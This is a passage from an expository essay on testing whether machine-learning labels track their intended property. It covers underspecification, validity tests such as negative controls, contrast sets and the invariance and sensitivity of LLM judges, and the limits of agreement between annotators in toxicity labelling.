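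"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports tests of 50 copies of one image classifier, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A larger classifier, which had also learned from a much bigger collection, was more accurate on both kinds of image, but its copies' accuracy still varied about 20 times as much on low-contrast images as on ordinary ones.

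Medical classifiers had the same problem. Ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic retinopathy varied more in AUROC on photographs from a camera type absent from their training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies were almost equally well calibrated on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly differed on the fifth. Copies of a network that identifies skin conditions varied in accuracy on one of the darker skin types by more than chance would readily explain. D'Amour and colleagues treat that result as exploratory, and the extra variation on another skin type was consistent with chance.

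D'Amour and colleagues also tested for the word-overlap shortcut that McCoy and colleagues found in BERT. They trained five copies of BERT from scratch, then trained each copy on MNLI 20 times, using a different seed each time. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI's main test, but their scores varied much more on most of the tests designed to expose shortcuts. The rank correlation between a model's MNLI score and its score on McCoy and colleagues' pairs was only 0.07, so choosing the model with the best MNLI score would not have helped avoid the shortcut.

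D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which a shortcut improves the test score. A surgeon may ink a lesion after learning something that the photograph does not show. A classifier that uses the ink will then beat one that uses only the lesion, and every copy should tend to learn to use the ink. With underspecification, an equally accurate model without the shortcut exists, but nothing in the training procedure favors it. Wide variation between copies therefore points to underspecification. Agreement between copies is weaker evidence, because they may all have learned the same shortcut, as the five types of network did with artificial sharpness in Zhang and colleagues' radiographs.

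In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) further trained a speech recognition model on 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings, using six different random seeds. The share of words that the six versions got wrong varied by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a separate collection of recordings. The version that did best on the audiobooks did worst on Common Voice.

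The researchers also measured how unequally each version treated different demographic groups. When they increased the training data from 100 to 460 hours of the same kind of clean recordings, the spread between seeds on this measure grew by 37%. Training on the 460 hours three times instead of once did not reduce the spread either. In 23 of 30 comparisons at 460 hours, changing the seed affected the results more than deliberately changing how the system compresses audio. After the researchers added 500 hours of more varied recordings, for a total of 960, this was true in only 6.

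Greater variety may explain the improvement at the last step, but that step also increased the amount of speech, and a separate test that changed only the variety was too small to give a significant result. The experiment does show that a large increase in data of the same kind can leave underspecification as bad as before, or make it worse.

### Data without labels

Labels are expensive, so developers often train classifiers on unlabelled cases. In *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models*, Cozman et al. (2003) showed that when a classifier's model is misspecified, adding unlabelled cases can increase its errors even where adding labelled cases would reduce them, because the unlabelled cases can worsen the model's bias.

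White's result suggests why more data might not help. Without labels, fitting selects the model that best describes the inputs. Suppose a model is meant to divide photographs of skin lesions into two groups, melanoma and benign, but the most obvious difference between the photographs is which of two cameras took them. The model may separate the diagnoses tolerably well when fitted to a few labelled images, but when it is fitted to a million unlabelled ones, the best-fitting groups may correspond to the cameras instead.

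Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, analysed a different use of unlabelled cases. Developers sometimes write several rules of thumb that each vote +1 or −1 on a case, and then estimate how accurate each rule is from how often the rules agree. Let *a* be a rule's accuracy minus its error rate, so that a rule that is right 80% of the time has *a* = 0.6. Let *c*₁₂ be the average product of the votes of rules 1 and 2, which is the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they disagree. If the rules make their mistakes independently, *c*₁₂ = *a*₁ × *a*₂, and with three rules

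*a*₁ = √(*c*₁₂ × *c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃)

This formula uses no true labels. If all three rules are right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, each *c* is 0.36 and the formula correctly gives 0.6.

Now suppose that rules 1 and 2 share some of their mistakes, perhaps because both look for the same word. They are still right 80% of the time, but they agree with each other in 80% of cases instead of 68%, which raises *c*₁₂ to 0.60. The formula now puts the accuracy of rules 1 and 2 at about 89% and that of rule 3 at about 73%. Rule 3 appears to be the worst because it does not share the others' mistakes. More unlabelled cases would only make these wrong figures more precise. (Models that estimate the accuracy of human raters from their agreement can fail in the same way.)

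Developers can estimate the accuracy of labelling rules from unlabelled cases by assuming that the rules vote independently. Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues proved that when some rules are dependent, this assumption adds a bias that more data doesn't remove. The bias is at most proportional to the number of dependent pairs of rules divided by the total number of rules. With labelled cases, a developer can compare each rule directly with the correct answer, and the error in its estimated accuracy shrinks towards zero as cases are added. But with either kind of data, a second bias remains if the developer then combines the votes as if they were independent.

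A partial remedy is to estimate a rule's accuracy with every pair of other rules and take the median, which works if most of the combinations contain no shared mistakes. In a test on real data, labels inferred from unlabelled cases had an F1 score of 64.8. The median correction raised this to 68.1, and using the same number of labelled cases gave 71.8.

### A better learner or better data?

Readers raised two objections to Steinhardt's article. One is that a capable learner would not keep fitting a line to an obvious curve, because a system able to do scientific work would try other kinds of curve and soon find that a quadratic fits best.

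This answers the example of the line well. If the data lie between 0 and 1 and the random noise in *y* has standard deviation 1, about 1,600 cases are typically enough for the estimated curvature to be three standard errors from zero. Once the model can fit a curve, more data of the same kind help bring that curve closer to the right shape.

More data points help only within the range the data cover. If the true function is *x*² and no data point has *x* above 1, a function that equals *x*² up to 1 and stays at 1 from there on fits the data just as well. But at *x* = 3 it predicts 1, and the true value is 9. A learner that prefers simple formulas would correctly choose *x*², but that preference does not come from the data.

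A more flexible model helps even less in the other examples. If the shop records the date of each purchase, the model can use the season as a rough guide to the temperature, but no model can recover the temperature from records that don't indicate it. In the melanoma example, a more flexible model can represent more rules that fit the images, including the ink rule, so flexibility alone does not favor the right one. A learner with wide medical knowledge might reject ink as a sign of cancer, but that knowledge comes from other data.

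The other objection is that the problem lies in the data, which may be too few, or plentiful but too narrow. This is true in the ink and epidemic examples, where the model could represent the truth but the available cases were also consistent with other answers. But plentiful, narrow data can cause this problem even when the model is correctly specified, as it was when D'Amour and colleagues modeled the epidemic. The reader who raised the objection had suggested that it happens only when the model is misspecified.

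Broader data also do not fix a model that cannot represent the true relationship. If the analyst collects data spread evenly between 0 and 3, the best line becomes 3*x* − 1.5. At *x* = 3 it predicts 7.5, which is better than 2.83 or 6.83 but still wrong, and more cases from that range will not change that.

| Example | Would a more flexible model help? | Which new data would help? |
|---|---|---|
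| Line fitted to a curve | Yes, within the range of the data | Cases outside that range, used with a model that can bend |
| Drink purchases without the temperature | Only if other inputs indicate the temperature | The temperature at each purchase |
| Ink beside every melanoma | No | Melanomas without ink and harmless moles with it |
| Early epidemic | No | How long patients stay infectious, how often people meet, or later case counts |
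| Rules that share mistakes | Yes, if it allows for the shared mistakes | Cases with correct labels |
| Medical bills in place of need | No | A more direct measure of health |

Useful new data may amount to only a small fraction of what the developer already has. Suppose a clinic has 100,000 images in which melanomas are marked with ink and moles are not, and it can afford 100 more. Another 100 images with the same pattern would not help distinguish a rule based on ink from one based on the lesion's structure. With 50 unmarked melanomas and 50 marked moles, the ink rule would get all 100 wrong, and the structure rule would get most of them right. Retraining on the enlarged set might still change little, because these exceptions would make up only 0.1% of it, so the developer would probably have to give them extra weight.

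## How can a label be tested against its property?

The clinic could use its 100 extra images, in which ink marks only the moles, to test the melanoma classifier instead of retraining it. If the classifier gets nearly all of them wrong, it is detecting ink, and the claim that its label tracks melanoma is false. If it gets most of them right, it doesn't depend on ink, but it might still depend on the camera or the patient's age.

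In general, failing a test can refute a claim of validity, but passing rules out only the faults that the test could have detected. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, adopts the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, one that would very probably have exposed a fault if there were one. Accuracy on the clinic's usual images is not a severe test of whether the classifier relies on ink, since every melanoma there is marked.

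### An independently measured outcome

The most direct test compares the output label with a measurement that did not come from the labelling process. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues compared a score trained on medical bills with patients' blood tests. Salaudeen and colleagues use "predictive validity" for agreement with a later outcome and "concurrent validity" for agreement with another validated assessment made under the same conditions.

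The tester should choose the outcome in advance and measure it in a random sample that includes cases the classifier labelled negative. If a clinic removed only the lesions its classifier flagged, it would not find the melanomas the classifier missed. The people who measure the outcome should not see the classifier's output.

If the output and the outcome disagree, at least one of them is a poor measure of the target property. The disagreement is evidence against the classifier only if there is reason to trust the outcome more than the output. If they agree, they may still both be wrong in the same way.

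Researchers sometimes test labels against a standard they haven't checked. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviewed papers that used large language models (LLMs) to measure things in text. The most common check, used for 39 tasks in 22 papers, was comparison with a "gold standard". For eight tasks, that standard came from an off-the-shelf tool such as LIWC, a text-analysis program. For six of those eight, the researchers had not checked how well the tool worked on their task.

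Human labels can also be the wrong comparison. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) argues that a language model can match human annotators without measuring the same construct as a survey. Suppose a model labels employees' emails to their managers "satisfied" or "dissatisfied". Human readers might agree with every label, but unhappy employees may write cheerful emails. A confidential survey of the same employees could reveal their dissatisfaction.

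### Several measures at once

Often no single outcome is good enough to settle whether a label tracks its property. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed comparing several imperfect measures. Measures of the same property should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different properties should not agree too closely (discriminant validity). But two measures can also correlate because they use the same method. For example, people who tend to agree with any statement will score high on every questionnaire that awards points for agreeing.

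To separate a property's effect on the scores from the method's effect, a tester measures at least two properties by at least two methods. Suppose a company sells a program that scores faces for anger and sadness. A tester photographs 300 volunteers and has them rate their own anger and sadness on a questionnaire, then repeats both steps. The correlations in the table are invented. Those in parentheses are reliabilities, or correlations between the first and second measurement.

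| | Program: anger | Program: sadness | Questionnaire: anger | Questionnaire: sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program: anger | (0.90) | | | |
| Program: sadness | 0.65 | (0.88) | | |
| Questionnaire: anger | 0.40 | 0.28 | (0.80) | |
| Questionnaire: sadness | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | (0.82) |

The program and the questionnaire correlate at 0.40 for anger and 0.30 for sadness. Both figures are clearly above zero, so there is some convergence. They should also exceed the correlations between measures that share neither property nor method, which are 0.25 and 0.28. The anger correlation is comfortably higher than both, but the sadness correlation is higher by so little that the difference could be chance.

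The program fails the next comparison. Its anger score should correlate more with the anger questionnaire than with its own sadness score, but the figures are 0.40 and 0.65. On the questionnaire, anger and sadness correlate at only 0.35, so a good part of the 0.65 probably comes from the program's method. Perhaps it gives high scores for both emotions to anyone with lowered brows. (Campbell and Fiske also look for the same pattern of correlations between properties under every method, which requires at least three properties.)

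Measures of two different traits can correlate more strongly than two measures of the same trait. In one study whose correlations Campbell and Fiske reprint, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The children's ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with the test's measure of courtesy.

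Part of the problem was noise. The courtesy measure had a reliability of 0.82 for the ratings and 0.28 for the word-association test. Two such measures with independent errors would correlate at only 0.48 (√(0.82 × 0.28)) even if they measured the same thing. A tester should allow for the reliability of both measures before treating a low correlation as a refutation.

A high correlation can also count against a measure if it is with a test of a different property. In R. L. Thorndike's data from 1936, three subtests of "social intelligence" correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, but between 0.29 and 0.48 with subtests of general mental alertness. The results gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

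A label that passes all these comparisons may still be wrong if the methods share a bias. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between methods as different as possible. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares scores that language models from seven providers gave to 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 constructs. Agreement was highest for sentiment and innovation, and lowest for integrity and the "specificity ratio". The poor agreement on integrity means some of those scores must be wrong. The good agreement on sentiment is weaker evidence that those scores are right, because the language models are not very different methods. The study therefore also compares their scores with traditional measures that use no language model.

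### Predicting the wrong thing

Coston turns discriminant validity into a statistical test for cases where nobody can observe the target property. The tester chooses one or more acceptable proxy outcomes and an "impermissible" outcome that the classifier should not predict. For a law school's admissions model, grades might be the acceptable outcomes and race the impermissible one. For a depression test, the impermissible outcome might be chronic pain.

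For each outcome, the tester uses Platt scaling to fit a separate curve that converts the classifier's score into a probability. The tester then calculates the prediction penalty for each person and outcome on new cases. The classifier passes if the penalty is significantly higher for the impermissible outcome. If there are several acceptable outcomes, the tester ranks each person's penalties, with 1 for the best-predicted outcome, and checks whether the impermissible outcome's average rank is significantly worse than chance. Coston treats any other result as inconclusive, because the sample may be too small.

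Coston applied the test to a model that used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year law grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but not for race, which it predicted better than any of the acceptable outcomes for 91% of students. Another version, which Coston trained to hide race from a second model, did not pass for race either.

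The result for race is less informative than it seems, because 93% of the students in the data were white. Imagine a useless score that is the same for everyone. After calibration, it gives every student a 93% chance of being white and about a 50% chance of good grades. With log loss, the penalty for race is −ln 0.93, or 0.07, for each white student. The penalty for either kind of grade is about 0.69. Race therefore ranks first or second for every white student, and its average rank is at most

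0.93 × 2 + 0.07 × 4 = 2.14

A pass requires an average significantly above 2.5, so the useless score would also fail. In this case, calibration does not prevent differences in base rates from distorting the comparison, although Coston argues that it has this effect.

Other evidence supports the concern about the original model. Its AUROC was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades, and AUROC does not depend on how common each outcome is. The evidence against the version trained to hide race is weaker. That version's correlation with race was 0.10, compared with 0.39 for the original model, and the base rate alone could explain why it did not pass. A fairer test would compare each penalty with the penalty a constant score would receive for the same outcome.

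Coston also tested COMPAS, a risk tool used by courts, with re-arrest as the acceptable outcome. The test did not show that COMPAS scores predict re-arrest better than they predict whether a defendant is under 25 (*p* ≈ 1). Base rates may have affected this result too, since only about a third of the highest-scoring tenth of defendants were under 25. The result for race was also inconclusive, with *p* = 0.0255, just above the threshold of 0.025. Coston notes that even a pass would not have shown that re-arrest is a good proxy for offending.

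### Negative controls

A negative control is a case where a sound method should find nothing. Economists who study a law's effects, for example, often check for the same effects before the law existed. To apply a negative control to a classifier, the tester can keep the data and the training procedure but replace the training label with an impermissible outcome, which is one that the input should not reveal. Researchers did this when they predicted beer drinking from knee X-rays.

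The replacement label determines which faults the test can find. If a tester assigns labels by tossing a coin, a classifier should do no better than chance on new cases, and a higher score suggests that test cases have leaked into the training data. Labelling each scan with the day of the week it was taken works better for finding shortcuts. If a network can predict the day from a chest radiograph, something in the images varies with the hospital's schedule, perhaps because staff use a portable machine at weekends.

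Such a result shows that a cue is available, but not that the disease classifier uses it. The tester must still check whether the classifier's output changes with the machine. Even if the network cannot predict the day, the images may contain shortcuts unrelated to the schedule.

Researchers use a similar control for probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a neural network's internal activations. A probe that identifies nouns and verbs from a language model's activations may be using grammatical information that the model has already computed, or it may have learned the task from its own training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) separates these explanations by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word.

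A linear probe on activations from the language model ELMo scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The second probe's high accuracy on real labels is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since the probe could memorise arbitrary labels almost as well. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units cut its score on random labels to 80.6% and barely changed its score on real ones.

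Low selectivity does not prove that the information is missing from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control differs too much from real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same label, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper's explanation is that the activations may contain information that helps with random labels, so the control score does not depend only on the probe.

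A control can also target a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers transplant them. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting a state's position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUROC on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so position does not fully explain their success.

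### Changing the property and little else

The test with ink beside the moles requires the clinic to suspect ink. A more general method is to change the property in a real case and leave nearly everything else alone. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) did this for ten language datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Researchers who knew each dataset well edited its test cases by hand, usually so that the correct label changed. In one dataset, a system has to decide whether a sentence about two photographs is true, and the researchers changed the number of dogs in a sentence from two to three. They called the edited versions of a case a contrast set. For most of the datasets, 1,000 edits would take 17 to 50 hours.

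A small edit that changes the correct label leaves many of the original shortcuts in place, and they now point to the wrong label. A BERT model that judged film reviews scored 93.8% on the original test and 84.2% on the edited reviews. The F1 score of a reading comprehension system fell from 79.9 to 54.2.

The edited cases might have been harder, so Gardner and colleagues also tested themselves on four of the datasets. Their score on film reviews barely changed after editing, from 94.3% to 93.9%. On Quoref, a set of questions about who or what a text refers to, their score fell by 6.8 points, so greater difficulty may explain part of the model's 15.1-point drop on that dataset.

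They also measured consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every version right, including the original. Suppose each review has one edited version with the opposite label. A program that always answers "positive" will be right half the time, but its consistency will be zero.

The method exposed a weakness in a program that analyses grammar. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the last two words belong with "ate", but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", they belong with "spaghetti". The program's consistency on pairs like this was 17.3%, although it scored 95.7% on a standard collection of sentences. It seemed to analyse each combination of words the same way, usually regardless of what came after "with". High consistency would not have proved that the program analysed grammar correctly in general, because no set of edits can cover every case.

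*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a tool based on software testing methods. An invariance test makes a change to the input that should not affect the output, while a directional expectation test makes one that should affect it in a known way. Neither requires labelled cases, because the tester compares two outputs of the same model.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried both on Google's commercial sentiment classifier, using tweets about airlines. Replacing one place name with another changed the result in 20.8% of tests. Adding a negative sentence such as "You are lame" made the score noticeably more positive in 34.6% of tests.

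A program that gives every tweet the same score would pass both tests, because the directional test requires only that the score not rise. CheckList also includes simple sentences with known labels, which would expose such a program.

Later work on language models that grade text, known as judges, has often tested invariance alone. *JudgeSense* (2026) reworded requests to 25 judges and measured how often their verdicts changed. A judge may give different verdicts when an identical request is repeated, so the study used each judge's agreement with itself on identical requests as a baseline. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on a task with an ordered scale and by no more than 0.057 on the others.

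### Invariance and sensitivity

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (August 2026), Chen and colleagues combine the two kinds of test. Let *J*(*x*) be a judge's verdict on a text *x*, and let *Tx* be the text after an edit *T*. They define

*S* = probability that *J*(*Tx*) = *J*(*x*), for edits that leave the property unchanged

*R* = probability that *J*(*Tx*) ≠ *J*(*x*), for edits that change the property

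*S* measures invariance and *R* measures sensitivity, so an ideal judge has *S* = 1 and *R* = 1. Suppose instead that *J* returns "acceptable" for every text. Then *J*(*Tx*) = *J*(*x*) for every edit *T*, whether or not the edit changes the property, so *S* = 1 and *R* = 0. Invariance testing alone cannot distinguish this judge from an ideal one.

Evidence that a judge responds to the property requires its sensitivity, *R*, to be higher than 1 − *S*, the rate at which irrelevant edits change the verdict. High sensitivity alone is not enough, because a judge that changes its verdict at random after a share *p* of all edits has *R* = *p* and *S* = 1 − *p*, so *R* equals 1 − *S* however large *p* is.

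Chen and colleagues studied whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. In the sentence "The method may improve forecasts in this basin," replacing "this basin" with "all basins" widens the claim's scope. Changing "may improve" to "improves" makes the claim stronger without widening its scope. Moving "in this basin" to the start of the sentence changes neither the scope nor the strength.

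One family of language models wrote the edits, another checked them, and a third supplied the judges. If a model had also decided which edits changed the meaning, judges that shared its errors would have scored too well. Chen and colleagues therefore had three people label all 478 sentence pairs without knowing which sentence was the original. They kept an edit only if most annotators' labels matched its intended effect, and dropped any type of edit on which pairwise agreement between annotators was below 75%. This left 246 edits that changed the claim and 96 that did not.

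Seven judges graded the claims on a numerical scale, and Chen and colleagues chose a cut-off for each judge that kept *S* at 0.90 or higher. On average, *S* was 0.945 and *R* was 0.319. Relevant edits changed the verdict about six times as often as irrelevant ones, so the judges responded to the property, but they missed about two-thirds of the relevant changes. *R* ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

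The table shows how often each type of edit changed the verdict.

| Edit | What it changes | Number of edits | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 31 | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Scope | 25 | 44.5% |
| Present one observation as a general fact | Scope | 26 | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Scope | 34 | 29.9% |
| Remove a condition | Strength | 33 | 37.9% |
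| Add a word such as "substantially" | Strength | 49 | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge such as "may" | Strength | 48 | 21.0% |
| Reorder clauses | Neither | 22 | 8.4% |
| Make the style more formal | Neither | 54 | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | Neither | 20 | 2.9% |

On average, the judges noticed 38.3% of changes in scope and 26.2% of changes in strength. All seven noticed changes in scope more often, though for one the difference was only 0.003. Unlike an overall accuracy figure, such a breakdown could show a developer which kinds of changes a judge misses.

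### How far the judge study goes

The invariance figure may be too high. Chen and colleagues planned five types of irrelevant edit but dropped the two that made sentences longer, because the annotators could not agree whether those edits changed the claim. Earlier studies found that length affects judges' verdicts, so the dropped edits were among those most likely to lower *S*.

The sensitivity figure depends on the cut-offs, since a lower requirement for *S* would have allowed a higher *R*. The comparison between judges is also uneven, because the two with the lowest *R* both had an *S* of 0.979, whereas the top two had 0.917 and 0.906. One of the low scorers used so few distinct grades that it had only two usable cut-offs. The formula for *R* also counts any change of verdict, even one in the wrong direction.

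There is no human score to compare with the judges' scores. The annotators saw both versions of a sentence side by side, but the judges appear to have graded each sentence separately, which is harder. People might also miss a deleted "may" if they read only one version. Gardner and colleagues tested themselves, and a similar test would be a good way to check this.

The study covers one property, in English, and does not give separate results for its four domains. Most of the judges are small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones might do better. The edits are to single sentences, and a judge may respond differently to the same change in a long document. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) examines how judges' responses depend on where a change occurs and what surrounds it.

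That paper also cites earlier work from 2026 on how judges react to meaningful changes, so Chen and colleagues were probably not the first to test sensitivity, although they believed they were. They have a stronger claim to being the first to measure sensitivity and invariance together. They also report in their abstract that instructions to be accurate affect scope and strength in opposite ways, but they say in the body of the paper that they did not measure this.

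Chen and colleagues ran a negative control on five public datasets that researchers use to test judges. Four of the datasets contain pairs of answers and label the better one. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to pick the better answer from surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. Guessing would match 50% of the labels. The classifiers matched 54.7% in RM-Bench, 62.4% in RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% in MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes.

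The reported range of 55% to 67% across five public sets covers only four of them, because the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings instead of pairs. The strings were three to five characters long, so they could include short words and carry some meaning.

A judge's agreement with such labels is weaker evidence of validity than it appears, since some of the agreement could come from surface features such as length. RewardBench tried to control for length by requiring the preferred answer to be no longer than the other one. In the published data, choosing the shorter answer is right for 59.7% of pairs.

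Chen and colleagues suggest that these flaws explain why nobody had noticed the judges' low sensitivity. The flaws can be only part of the explanation, because a judge that matches 90% of MT-Bench's labels must be doing more than these simple classifiers. Another likely reason is that two answers to the same question usually differ in many ways, so a judge can pick the better one without noticing every overstatement.

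### Testing an urgent-message classifier

Suppose a group of clinics has a program that reads patients' messages and labels some of them "urgent". It was trained to predict whether a nurse had phoned the patient within two hours. The clinics want to know whether the label identifies patients who need to see a doctor that day. They could start with the tests that take the least work and stop to investigate after any failure.

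1. Write down the definition of "urgent" and the results that would count against the label. For example, the clinics might decide in advance that missing more than one urgent patient in ten is unacceptable.

2. Run negative controls on the existing messages. Train the same model on coin-toss labels, then on the day of the week. Next, restore the real labels but delete every word about symptoms, medicines and illnesses. If the AUROC is 0.86 with the full messages and 0.82 without the medical words, most of what the model needs is available elsewhere. Perhaps nurses phone back sooner when a message arrives early in the morning.

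3. Have staff write 200 edits that change the urgency and 200 that do not. "Chest pain since this morning" could become "chest pain last spring", and a harmless edit could add a greeting or a spelling mistake. Doctors who do not know the purpose of each edit should decide which ones change the urgency. Report *S* and *R* for each type of edit, because an overall *R* of 0.80 could hide an *R* of 0.30 for edits that insert "not".

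4. Compare the program's urgency score with other measures. Doctors could phone 300 patients and rate both urgency and distress, and a separate program could score the distress in each message. If the urgency score correlates more with distress than with the doctors' ratings of urgency, the program may mainly be detecting alarmed writing.

5. Have doctors examine a random sample of patients on the day they write, without seeing the program's label. This is the most expensive test, but it is the only one that directly measures how many urgent patients the program misses. If 5% of messages are urgent, a sample of 500 will contain about 25 urgent patients. An estimated sensitivity of 80% would then have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, too wide to check the limit of one in ten. The clinics could examine a larger share of the patients whom either the program or a nurse considers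 urgent, and a smaller share of the rest, then weight the results to match the full set of messages.

6. Repeat the edits and the examinations at a clinic that supplied no training data. Its patients may describe symptoms differently, and its nurses may have different habits about whom they phone first.

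## Does agreement between labellers show that a label is right?

The tests for the urgent-message program rely on doctors to judge which messages are urgent. Doctors can disagree, so a careful clinic would have two of them label the same messages separately and report how often their labels match. Researchers who label text do this routinely, and they often cite a high rate of agreement as evidence that the labels are sound. The strength of that evidence depends on why the labellers agree.

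### Agreement beyond chance

Two people will sometimes choose the same label by chance. Suppose two moderators each label 30 of the same 1,000 comments "toxic". They both choose "toxic" for 5 comments and "not toxic" for 945, so they agree on 95%. But moderators who picked their 30 comments at random would agree on about 94%, because most comments would get "not toxic" from both.

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds that level:

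κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both labellers kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. For the two moderators, *p*ₑ is 0.03² + 0.97², or 0.942, and kappa is only 0.14. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure on the same scale that also works for more than two labellers.

Kappa corrects only for the agreement that random labelling would produce. If two moderators label every comment with a swear word "toxic", kappa counts their agreement in full, whether or not the comments are toxic.

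The table shows how much this can matter if half of all comments are toxic and each moderator is equally accurate on toxic and harmless ones.

| Accuracy of each moderator | Their mistakes | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Independent | 82% | 0.64 |
| 80% | Independent | 68% | 0.36 |
| 80% | Half in common | 80% | 0.60 |
| 70% | All in common | 100% | 1.00 |

The least accurate pair of moderators has the highest kappa. Two moderators who are each 80% accurate and make independent mistakes agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. When they make the same mistake, they agree on a label they would have disagreed on if only one of them had been wrong.

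Low agreement is more informative than high agreement. If each comment has only one right label, at least one of two moderators is wrong whenever they differ. Two moderators who differ on 32% of comments therefore have an average accuracy of at most 84%. High agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, since two people who always agree could be wrong every time.

Projects often try to raise agreement by having labellers discuss their differences and settle on a rule. This makes the labels more accurate if the rule fits the property. If the rule is that swearing counts as toxic, agreement will rise, but labellers will mislabel friendly swearing more consistently than before.

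### Toxic comments and who labels them

Websites use classifiers to find toxic comments, and developers usually train them on labels from paid annotators. In 2019, researchers found that toxicity ratings in several widely used collections of labelled tweets correlated with features of African American English. Classifiers trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label a tweet "offensive" if it was in that dialect.

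An annotator who doesn't know a dialect may take an ordinary phrase for an insult. Other annotators with the same background will tend to make the same mistake, so a majority vote among them would not correct it. In one experiment, annotators were significantly less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive when their attention was drawn to a tweet's dialect or its author's likely race. The text was the same in both cases, so the labels depended on what annotators knew or assumed about the speaker. This doesn't prove that the more lenient labels were right.

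Annotators also disagree often. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a collection of social media posts that annotators sorted into hate speech, offensive and normal. They disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. Of 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 (42.6%) had votes only for "hate speech" and "offensive". The paper suggests that people draw the line between those two categories in different places, which is plausible. The other 545 posts each had at least one vote for "normal", so in most of these disputes the annotators disagreed about whether the post was offensive at all.

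One response is to ask the people the language targets. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, did this for three slurs that some Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women have reclaimed as signs of solidarity. They had 21 annotators from these groups label 100 posts per slur. One question was whether the annotator would report the post as hate speech. Agreement on this question (alpha) was 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21 for the three slurs, not far above chance.

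The study was small, with six to nine untrained annotators per slur. Some of the disagreement may come from missing information, because the posts often gave no clear sign of who had written them or why. But asking annotators to assume that the author belonged to the group barely helped. On whether to report a post, alpha was 0.18 under that assumption and 0.15 when they assumed an outsider had written it. In interviews, seven annotators described personal histories that seemed to explain some of the disagreement. Belonging to the group may help a person recognise a friendly use, but it does not lead members to a single answer that a developer could treat as correct.

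Better labelling would settle only some disagreements. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments in context, annotators reviewed a sample of their disagreements to find the causes. Some were plain errors, and others followed from an earlier disagreement about the same comment. In a third group, the different answers were all correct. The annotators could not categorise the rest. A developer who takes the majority vote treats all these disagreements as errors by the minority.

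A developer can instead keep every vote and record who cast it. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists toxicity datasets that do this, including one with annotators from five English-speaking countries and another that records its annotators' attitudes to race and free speech. With such data, a developer can train a classifier to predict how a named group would rate a comment. This property is narrower than toxicity, but a developer could check the predictions by surveying the group.

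### More than one defensible rating

A single annotator may also think two labels are defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares a *forced choice*, in which the annotator must still give one answer, with a *response set*, in which the annotator marks every answer that could reasonably apply.

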